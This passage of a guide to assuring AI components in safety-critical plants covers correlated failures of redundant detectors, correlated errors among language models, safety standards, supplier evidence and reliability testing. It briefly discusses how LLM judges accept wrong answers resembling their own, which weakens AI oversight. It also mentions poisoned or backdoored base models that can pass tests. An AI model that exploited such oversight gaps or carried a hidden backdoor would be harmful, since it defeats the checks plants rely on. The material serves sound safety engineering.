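Some disagreements reveal a problem with the system itself. If one analyst puts the image rate under the supplier's control and another puts it under the plant's, the contract may not specify who sets it. The plant needs to settle that before it relies on the cameras.

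## Why backups that share data or a base model fail together

Suppose the plant with the leak detector buys a second one from another supplier and sends an alert if either finds a leak. Both suppliers may have fine-tuned the same downloaded network, or bought images from a company that labels a leak only if water is visible. A diagram of the system in operation would not show this, only two separate detectors, each with its own server and line to the control room. If both suppliers bought images from that company, both detectors would probably miss the white crusts that slow leaks leave on hot pipes, and the backup would add almost no protection against those leaks.

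The labelling rule produces a common cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a source of error. It also produces what McDermid and colleagues define as a common mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. A flood that stops a pump and short-circuits a computer causes only the first kind, because the two machines fail in different ways. An analyst can find a shared power cable on a runtime diagram because both systems depend on it during operation. The labelling rule had its effect months earlier, so it does not appear on the diagram.

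### Why separate development is not enough

If two detectors each miss 1% of leaks and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same leak only 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%). Engineers once hoped to get this benefit by having separate teams write versions of the same program. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the benefit is usually smaller than this calculation predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

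Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of all the versions that developers might produce that would fail on input *x*. It measures how difficult *x* is. If someone picks two versions at random, each fails on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*), so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

Here E[*θ*] is the average failure rate of a single version, and Var(*θ*) is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. The last step follows from the definition of variance. Since variance is never negative, the chance of a joint failure is at least the square of the average failure rate. It equals the square only if every input is equally difficult.

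In the leak example, both detectors miss 0.01% of leaks if all leaks are equally hard to detect. Now suppose that 98% of leaks are easy, so both detectors always catch them, and that the other 2% are hard, so each detector misses half of them. Each detector still misses 1% of all leaks, but both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 0.5% of all leaks and fifty times as many as before. (The formula gives the same answer: 0.01² + 0.0049 = 0.005.) If the first detector misses a leak, the second has a 50% chance of missing it too, because the first detector misses only hard leaks.

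Engineers often model common-cause failures with a beta factor, the probability that when one channel fails, the others also fail from the same cause. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites hardware values from 0.07 to 0.4. A fixed beta factor assumes that improving the components reduces joint failures at the same rate as single failures, but Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether it does.

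Adding more versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In a hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee, the average version fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs and the system takes a majority vote. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but their model requires seventeen. Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of detectors would miss a certain leak, a majority of three misses it about 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large number almost always misses it.

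These results are averages over all the pairs or groups that developers might produce. A particular pair may do much better, but a buyer needs evidence about that pair before claiming that it does.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

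Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, based on the published test statistic. They actually did so 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that the researchers had analysed occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others for everyone.

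Most of the students had little professional experience and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this and did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. But their students shared little besides a specification. Two AI models may also share training examples or a base model, which gives them more ways to fail together.

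### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
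| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. These effects are small compared with the gap between 42% and 13%, so buying from two companies removes only part of the problem. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the other factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

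Random guessing is a low baseline, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models seem to share errors. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters more for a leak detector, because two yes-or-no detectors that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer.

The benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen models that were each right 80% of the time would reach about 99.6% by majority vote if their errors were unrelated. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which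 one. A plant with several leak detectors can make use of a correct minority more easily by sending an alert whenever any detector finds a leak, if it can accept the extra false alarms.

Shared errors also weaken a check in which one model judges another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first had to measure similarity fairly, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. In the leak example, the detectors agree on 98.02% of leaks if their misses are unrelated and on 99% if they share the hard ones. The difference looks trivial, although joint misses are fifty times as common. A better measure compares the agreement with what chance would produce:

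*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This gives 0 for the unrelated detectors and about 0.49 for the others. The researchers' version, CAPA, also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. They found that this happens because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

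Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Both studies are from 2025 and cover models that are now old, so they don't measure how similar today's best models are. But they give a plant reason to doubt that a beta factor measured on one generation of models will hold for a more accurate one.

### Making the backup different

The easiest way to get a second detector is to train the first one again with the images in a different order. The copy will differ from the original, but Adelard considers the effects of such changes unpredictable, so the developers can't know beforehand whether it will differ on the leaks that matter. Combining such copies may help with a new camera, where their answers are likely to vary, but is unlikely to help with crusts, because every copy learned from the same labels.

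A plant could instead give one detector two slightly different views of the same scene. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a similar experiment on the programs from Knight and Leveson's study. When a program failed on an input, the probability that it failed again on a slightly altered input ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A second view might help the detector catch a faint spray near the threshold, but it would not help with a crust, which looks the same from either angle.

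Training the backup on different images addresses shared labelling errors, provided that different specialists wrote its labelling rule. If both detectors start from the same pre-trained base model, any flaw or backdoor in that model can affect both. Using a different base model for the backup removes that shared source of failure, though the two base models may have learned from many of the same public images.

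Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that developers deliberately produce by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[*θ*_A] × E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, two versions can, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones. For example, if each detector misses half of a different 2% of leaks and catches the rest, each misses 1% of all leaks, but they never miss the same one.

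The formula also shows that the most accurate backup is not always the best. A second detector that misses 3% of leaks, with errors unrelated to the first detector's, leaves 0.03% of leaks unnoticed. A twin of the first detector that misses 1% leaves 0.5% unnoticed if it tends to miss the same leaks.

A non-AI instrument avoids shared training data. Littlewood and colleagues use the term functional diversity for combining subsystems with different principles, inputs and technology, such as aircraft instruments that estimate altitude in different physical ways. But the plant's drain gauge shares no software with the cameras and still misses the same slow leaks, so the covariance for those leaks is positive. A humidity sensor might do better because it can respond to the water that evaporates.

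Adelard doubts that a conventional system could usually take over an AI's whole task and expects a person to take over instead. A conventional check that covers only the cases the AI is likely to miss can still be worthwhile. Operators are a weak backup for missed leaks if they look at images only after an alert.

Keeping development teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because the separation would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. A plant faces the same choice when one supplier discovers the problem with crusts. The plant should tell the other supplier, even though the two detectors will then have more in common.

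### Marking shared sources in a system model

An analyst should draw each upstream source once and connect it to every component that depends on it. Giving each detector its own box called "training data" hides the connection between them, just as the runtime diagram did. Each entry should name the exact version of the base model or labelling rule, because two suppliers may use different names for the same thing. If the diagram becomes crowded, a table is easier to check.

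| Source | First detector | Second detector | Drain gauge | Humidity sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | Yes | Unknown | No | No |
| Rule that a leak must show water | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Assumption that leaks leave liquid water | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lighting in the hall | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rented server | Yes | No | No | No |

The third row is easy to overlook because it is an idea rather than something a supplier delivered. Analysts can look for such rows by describing, for each hazard, one event that would defeat all the protections against it. They should treat "unknown" as "yes" until the supplier shows otherwise. The detectors' test images also need a row because they may follow the same labelling rule.

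The plant can then check the table by running both detectors on the same real leaks, including crusts. Suppose each misses 10 leaks out of 1,000. If their misses were unrelated, we would expect 0.1 joint misses, so even three or four would point to a shared source, perhaps one that nobody has marked. Finding no joint misses would be weaker evidence, because the joint miss rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, thirty times the 0.01% the plant would get by multiplying the two miss rates.

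## What evidence to ask for, and what to do when a supplier holds it

A plant can record a detector's base model as "unknown", but eventually somebody has to ask the supplier which one it used. It makes sense to start from a claim in the safety case and ask for the records that would support it. Asking for every training record instead is unlikely to work, because the supplier would resist and the plant might not know which records mattered even if it received them.

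### From a hazard to a count of images

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while a model is being developed. At each of its six stages, the developers produce records and use them to fill in a template for part of the safety argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a self-driving car that has to find stop signs in camera images.

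| Stage | Claim in the stop-sign example | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector has to find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the car and its surroundings |
| 2. Model requirements | An accuracy score of at least 0.90, in all the listed conditions | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The images cover those conditions | Data requirements, a log of how the team made the data set, checks on the result |
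| 4. Learning | The type of model, its settings and the way the team trained it suit the task | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on images that its developers have not seen | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | It still does so on the car's own hardware | List of assumptions, integration tests |

The claim that the images prepare the detector for heavy rain begins with a hazard, which is that the car misses a stop sign and drives through a junction. In stage 1, engineers decide how many misses would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and convert that into a requirement for single frames. In stage 2, experts list the conditions that could hide a sign. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Stage 3 turns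 the list into a requirement for images of every combination that can occur, up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728. The developers then count their images, find too few with heavy rain, and add synthetic ones.

An assessor can therefore ask for the count of images by weather and the log entry on how the team made the synthetic rain. If the entry gives no reason to think that the synthetic rain looks like real rain in this camera's images, the claim is weak however many images there are.

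AMLAS requires developers to show both that the data meet the requirements and that the requirements are the right ones. The second is easier to neglect. The list of conditions in the example includes rain and fog but not snow, so checking that the images cover every listed condition would not reveal that none of them show snow.

The accuracy score, mean average precision, needs the same scrutiny because it combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors in one number between 0 and 1. A detector that raised no false alarms and placed every sign correctly, but missed 8% of them, would score about 0.92. It would pass the stage 2 requirement but fail the stage 1 requirement, which allows it to miss only 5%. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to justify the threshold against the original requirements. An assessor should read that justification before the test results.

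The earlier handbook *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) contains two medical cases that show how much a short record can reveal. In one, a model that examined retinal images made 30% fewer errors when researchers changed only how they settled disagreements over labels. Instead of taking a majority vote of three specialists, they had the same three discuss each case until they reached a decision. A hospital that compares two suppliers' error rates therefore needs to know how each supplier settled its labels. In the other case, 93.6% of the patients in the data for a model that predicts acute kidney failure were men, which a simple count would have shown before training.

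Hawkins and colleagues also cover data collected for another purpose. A model for British hospitals might need X-rays representative of the machines in use there. If the developers have only American images, they have to record how patients, hospital policies and equipment differ between the two countries, and how those differences affect the images' validity. A supplier can share this explanation even if it can't release the images.

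AMLAS has limits that matter to a buyer. It is mainly for supervised learning and was not designed with large language models in mind. It takes the requirements for the whole system as given, so most of the design strategy needs a separate analysis. Its requirements for inherited models are also fairly loose, so a team could fill in every blank in its templates and still know almost nothing about the original training. In the stop-sign example, the developers start from a network trained for a self-driving lorry and justify this by the similarity of the driving scenes. The similarity is a good reason to expect the network to have learned useful features, but it is no evidence that the lorry's images had correct labels or that nobody had planted a backdoor.

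Teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm and to emergency braking for pedestrians, among other systems, so it is workable. It is harder to establish whether it makes systems safer, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it. One of their examples suggests that the records should continue after delivery. When hospitals began using an AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer, it emerged that the AI could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard during design, so the team had to reopen its hazard analysis.

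### Standards for cars and aircraft

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. ISO issues a PAS, or publicly available specification, before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 has much in common with AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues say informed work on it. The main difference is that AMLAS supplies templates for the safety argument, while ISO/PAS 8800 fits AI into the car industry's existing standards on faults and on hazards that arise without any fault. It also defines a separate lifecycle for data sets, from requirements through collection and checking to maintenance, which includes a safety analysis of the data set. A car maker can ask its supplier for that analysis by name.

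The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform well enough on new inputs. Its 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA usefully distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", the converted copy that runs on the aircraft. Developers have to verify the inference model as well, so they can't rely on tests of a full-precision model if the aircraft will carry a compressed one.

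SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint aviation standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been working on TS 22440, which covers AI in safety functions across industries. It builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that Adelard includes in its survey of recent standards. A supplier that says it follows ARP6983 or TS 22440 should name the edition or draft, because requirements can change between drafts.

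A buyer can use these documents as a list of the records a careful developer would have, but has a right to see those records only if a contract or a regulator grants it.

### Two legs in the nuclear industry

British nuclear inspectors expect the case for a computer-based safety system to have two parts. The first is production excellence, or good development work. The second is independent confidence-building, in which a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably using different methods. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, explains how the two parts relate.

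How much of this a system needs depends on its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on any one occasion when it is needed. Without a robust justification, an operator should claim no better than about 0.3, or three failures in every ten demands. Operators usually justify a better figure with the two legs. ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the best that anyone can currently claim for a single computer-based safety system, even with both legs.

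If the first leg has a weakness, the operator has to compensate with work aimed at that weakness. For example, if a supplier can't say who labelled its radiographs, the plant could have its own specialists label a new set and test the weld model on it. But the plant can't also count that test as its independent check. ONR wants the two uses of a technique to be suitably different, so the plant might need a second set of radiographs and other specialists. Strength in one leg can reduce what inspectors expect of the other, but both have to be sound, so a plant can't make up for a complete lack of development records just by testing more.

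AI makes both legs weaker. In the first, nobody can trace the design intent through to the weights. In the second, a standard technique is static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Analysts can do this for the software around the weld model, but in the weights they would find only millions of numbers. They can also test the model, but they need someone to say which welds are really cracked. If they ask the specialists who wrote the supplier's labelling rule, the check is not very independent.

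It is also unclear what should count as a fault. When independent checks find many faults in conventional software, ONR expects the operator to review the production process for similar faults, not just correct the known ones. That rule depends on a sound process leaving few faults. A weld model with 96% accuracy makes 40 errors in every 1,000 images even if its developers did everything right. The plant needs to agree beforehand which errors would trigger such a review. Forty errors spread across all types of weld might be acceptable, but ten on one type of joint would suggest a gap in the data.

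For the most important safety functions, ONR expects at least one of the protective systems to work without a computer. This limits the damage if both legs of the case for the AI are weaker than they looked.

### A list for each activity

The table applies this to the weld model, assuming that a supplier fine-tuned a downloaded network and a cloud company runs it. The data questions follow the principles of relevance, integrity and completeness.

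| Activity | Claim | Evidence to ask for | Usual holder | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The images represent the plant's welds, scanners and types of crack, with correct labels | Counts by source and type of crack, the labelling rule, the log of copied or synthetic images | The supplier, and for the downloaded network its original developer | Test on the plant's own radiographs with new labels, and use the model only on the kinds of weld tested |
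| Training | Training rewarded the model for finding cracks, and its test score isn't a matter of luck | The loss, the runs tried, the reason for choosing this one, saved versions | The supplier | Test on radiographs that the supplier has never seen |
| Compute provision | The copy in use behaves like the copy that passed the tests | Exact version and number format, tests on the machines in use, a log of changes | The cloud company | Run a fixed copy on the plant's own machines |
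| AI design strategy | Something else protects the plant when the model is wrong | Hazard analysis, dated decisions with reasons | The plant, and the supplier for the type of model | Repeat the analysis, and assume that the model misses cracks |

The last row lists the only evidence that the plant largely controls. The evidence in the first row is the hardest to get, because the supplier may never have seen the images used to train the network it downloaded.

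### Why buyers often can't find out

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds engineering safety research, commissioned *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources on AI in engineered systems. The review concludes that the opacity of AI supply chains is a structural barrier to safety. It argues that explaining a model's outputs at the point of use can't make up for missing information about earlier stages.

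In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, a summary of the findings, Coldicutt writes that buyers of AI tools often can't find out where training data came from or how much human labour lies behind a supposedly automated system. Proprietary products, companies' policies on what they publish, and supply chains spread over many countries make this worse. As a result, buyers frequently lack the information they need for a meaningful risk assessment.

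The review covers more than an assessor of the weld model would need, because its idea of safety includes the working conditions of data labellers and the environmental impact of computing. Labelling conditions can also affect accidents, since badly paid, rushed labellers are more likely to skip doubtful images. The review is limited as evidence of how common the problem is. The team spent 20 days on the search, included news reports and social media posts, and did not measure how often suppliers refuse a request. But the conclusion agrees with what nuclear regulators heard from industry. In its sandboxing project, ONR noted that intellectual property may become an obstacle when operators ask vendors for evidence about AI components or training data.

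ONR does not accept this as an excuse. A nuclear operator may pass work to a contractor, but it remains legally accountable for safety. It must be an "intelligent customer", with enough in-house knowledge to judge what it is buying. ONR found that these skills are currently scarce in the nuclear sector, so some operators may not know what to ask for even when a supplier is willing to answer.

### What European law brings to light

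The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to document general-purpose AI models. These models, mainly large language models, can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Act entitles different readers to different amounts of information.

| Who can see it | What the provider has to supply |
|---|---|
| The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | How the provider trained and tested the model, its main design choices and reasons, where the data came from and how the provider filtered them, and the computing used |
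| Companies that build the model into their own systems | What the model can and can't do, how to integrate it, and the type, origin and filtering of its data |
| The public | A summary of the training content and a policy on copyright |

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

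Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. That is about 500 times as many as it took to train the largest models in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 70 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. Above it, a provider has to test the model against attacks, assess and reduce risks on a European scale, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is a rough guide to a model's general capability, but it doesn't measure the danger of a particular use. A small model used in a control room could do more harm than a much larger one that only drafts letters.

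The documentation duties for general-purpose models keep their original dates. The timetable changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025, and that the European Parliament and member states took up in 2026, mainly postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as safety components in electricity supply, and August 2028 for AI inside products that already need approval, such as medical devices.

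The delay matters to buyers because it postpones a rule on component suppliers. Under that rule, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system has to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Until the rule applies, a hospital or its supplier has to negotiate such terms without a legal requirement to rely on.

For a safety assessor, the Act leaves large gaps. The weld model and the leak detector start from networks that only score images. The documentation duties don't cover these networks because they are not general-purpose models. The Act also exempts providers of many free, open-source models from the duty to inform companies that use the models, unless the models pose systemic risk. A plant that wants to keep its data on site would probably choose a model it can download, so it may receive less information than a cloud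 customer. The Act is also not British law, so a plant in Britain may benefit from documents that a provider writes for the European market but probably can't demand them.

Even a company entitled to the information won't learn everything it needs. The Act does not entitle it to a list of the reward signals, an account of faults during training, the number of runs the provider tried, or advance notice when the provider compresses the model or moves it to other servers. The public summary must name the websites that supplied the most text, but 250 poisoned documents could easily come from a site too small to be listed. The authorities can ask for more than customers can, but they don't assess whether a model suits a particular hospital or plant.

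### Working without the full record

A buyer can first ask for a component inventory. Software companies already list the parts of a program in a "bill of materials", so customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and data sets. An inventory for the weld model would name the downloaded network, the fine-tuning data and the exact versions of both. It should also give a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

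An inventory takes little work to produce, and it can fill in the "unknown" beside a shared base model if it includes the hash of the original network. The hashes of the finished detectors aren't enough, because fine-tuning changes the weights and gives two detectors built on the same network different hashes. An inventory lists only what the supplier knows and chooses to declare, and its hashes can prove that two files are identical but not that either works well.

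A contract can secure what the inventory doesn't. For the weld model, useful terms would be:

- The supplier keeps the same weights, number format and software in service until the plant accepts a change.
- It gives notice of any change, including changes by its own suppliers.
- It reports faults that it or other customers discover.
- It keeps its training records for as long as the plant uses the model, and opens them to investigators after an accident.

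If the plant takes six weeks to retest a model and the supplier gives 30 days' notice before switching off the old version, the plant will have no approved model for 12 days. It needs longer notice or a way to work without the AI for those 12 days. ONR also wants supply arrangements to allow for secure updates that the operator can trace, because a change can invalidate earlier evidence.

Contracts have weaknesses. A large AI company has little reason to rewrite its terms for one hospital, and a supplier can't promise records it never received. If a supplier breaks its promise, the plant may get compensation, but that doesn't help it find a cracked weld. Contract terms help most with compute provision, where the plant mainly needs things to stay the same, and less with data, where the damage may have happened years before anyone signed.

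Independent testing works best when the task is narrow and an expert can recognise the right answer. ONR makes this point about weld radiographs, where a model's results are easier to check than those of a generative model with many uses. The plant should choose the test images itself, include difficult cases such as faint cracks and unusual joints, and keep the images secret so that the supplier can't train on them. A model with a backdoor could still pass every test.

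The plant can also limit what it uses the model for. Suppose the supplier has no record of which joints its images show, and the plant has enough radiographs of straight pipe welds for a good test but hardly any of branch connections. The plant could use the model on straight pipe welds and leave branch connections to inspectors. It could also use the model only to recheck welds that an inspector has already examined, which needs much less evidence but saves little time.

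At ONR's figure of 0.3, an AI can fail on 30% of demands and still improve a safety case. If inspectors miss one crack in 100 and the model catches 70% of those, the plant would miss only three in 1,000. This assumes that the model is no worse on the cracks inspectors miss than on others, which the plant would have to check, because such cracks are probably hard for both. Operators also can't keep lowering the claimed failure rate indefinitely by adding more such systems. Three systems that each fail on 30% of demands would together fail on only 2.7% if their failures were unrelated. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of such calculations, and to expect a combined claim no better than about 10% from several low-integrity systems unless the operator justifies them to the higher standard.

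I think the plant should refuse the product when a missing record concerns a serious hazard, tests can't provide the missing information, and no other safeguard covers the hazard.

A branch connection that only the AI will examine would meet that description if the supplier can't say whether its images included branch connections. But if the plant refuses, it will keep missing whatever its inspectors miss today. Before deciding, the plant should compare the AI with its inspectors' record and with alternatives such as an ultrasonic scan.

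### Secrecy and confidential access

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to withhold records. Choosing and labelling data is expensive, and a competitor who saw the labelling rule and the training settings could copy years of work. Publishing the sources of the data would also help an attacker decide where to plant poisoned examples. Patients may have agreed to the use of their medical images for training, but not to the release of those images to every hospital that buys the model. A supplier may also have less legitimate reasons, such as doubts about whether it had permission to use the data.

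Few of these reasons apply to an assessor who reads the records in confidence. The supplier could let an independent specialist examine the development log on its own premises, under an agreement not to copy or disclose it. One assessment could serve many customers, which would reduce the cost for each and give a small hospital access it could not negotiate alone.

Often the assessor doesn't need to see the data. To look for a shortcut like the one in the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, an assessor could send the supplier a short program that counts positive and negative labels for each hospital. The supplier would run it and return a small table, which would show any large difference between hospitals in the share of positive labels, without sharing any images. The assessor would still have to confirm that the supplier ran the program on the real training set, for instance by watching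 the run and comparing the files' hashes with those in the inventory.

Confidential access leaves the plant dependent on the assessor's judgement. A certificate marked only "satisfactory" is of little use in a safety case because the plant can't tell which claims it supports. The plant should insist on a report that names the model version, lists the records the assessor read and those the supplier withheld, and gives a finding on each claim. It should also know who paid the assessor and whether the supplier could change the report. If the supplier withheld the list of training runs, for example, the plant still has no evidence that the test score wasn't luck, and needs to test the model on its own radiographs.

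## How much testing upstream evidence saves, and what an update undoes

When a supplier withholds its records, a plant has to make up for them with tests, and simple statistics show roughly how many it needs. Suppose the plant wants to connect its leak detector to a valve that closes automatically when a pipe bursts. In its safety case, the plant would claim that the detector misses fewer than one burst in 1,000. To support the claim, engineers stage bursts on a test rig, and each burst is one trial.

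### Testing alone

If the detector misses a burst with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engineers can claim 95% confidence that the true figure is below *p* once a detector that bad would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

A claim of one in 1,000 needs 2,995 clean trials, and a claim of one in 10,000 needs 29,956. (Dividing 3 by the claimed probability, *p*, gives nearly the same answer.) At ten bursts a day, the first claim takes ten months of testing and the second takes more than eight years. The second claim is already at ONR's limit for a single computer-based system.

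Testing cannot, in practice, establish more demanding claims. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only 50%.

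The figure of 2,995 also depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that the trials are independent. If the engineers use 30 arrangements of the rig and repeat each one 100 times, they may learn little more than they would from 30 trials. When Salako and Muhammad (2026) allowed for some doubt about independence in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a growing run of successes at first raised the confidence they could justify and then lowered it towards zero, because a very long run may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

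The staged bursts must also resemble real ones in their mix of pipes, lighting and steam, the detector must stay the same throughout, and the testers must notice every miss. If they overlook half of the misses, 2,995 apparently clean trials support only the claim that the detector misses no more than one burst in 500. Testers are unlikely to overlook a miss on a rig, where everyone knows that a pipe has burst, but quite likely to do so if the plant counts months of ordinary operation as trials.

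### Adding evidence about how the developers made the model

Now suppose the supplier's records give the plant some confidence, *θ*, that the detector misses at most one burst in 100,000. Call that lower figure *ε*. Bayes' rule can combine this confidence with the test results, but it normally needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. An assessor rarely has evidence for that much detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a prior for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can dominate the result when tests produce few or no failures.

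Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by considering every prior that agrees with what the assessor knows and using the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. It draws on work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which starts from the premise that a safety claim is rarely certain.

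In the detector's case, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. With probability *θ*, the detector is only just as good as the records suggest and misses bursts at the rate *ε*. Otherwise, it misses them at a rate barely above *p*, which makes the claim false but is as hard as possible for tests to expose. After *n* clean trials, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

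If *θ* = 0.9, 900 of 1,000 detectors would be good and 100 would be bad. After 755 trials each, about 893 of the good ones and 47 of the bad ones would still have a clean record, so a detector with a clean record is good with probability 893/940, or 95%.

| Confidence *θ* before testing | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in one in 1,000 | Days at ten bursts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,191 | 520 |
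| 0.5 | 2,973 | 298 |
| 0.8 | 1,574 | 158 |
| 0.9 | 755 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Testing alone takes 2,995 trials. A *θ* of 0.5 saves almost none of them, and a *θ* of 0.9 saves three-quarters. The comparison is a little loose because 95% has a different meaning in each case. For testing alone, it is how often a bad detector would fail the test, whereas in the table it is the probability that this detector meets the claim, given what the assessor believed beforehand.

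Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. An assessor relying on testing alone needs 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

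The method has limits even when everyone agrees on *θ*. As Zhao and colleagues point out, no amount of testing will support a claim better than *ε*, because the assessor's starting beliefs give no reason to trust anything beyond it. The result is also conservative only for the claim being assessed. A different claim, such as the chance of no failure in the next 500 demands, has a different least favourable prior (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

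### One missed burst

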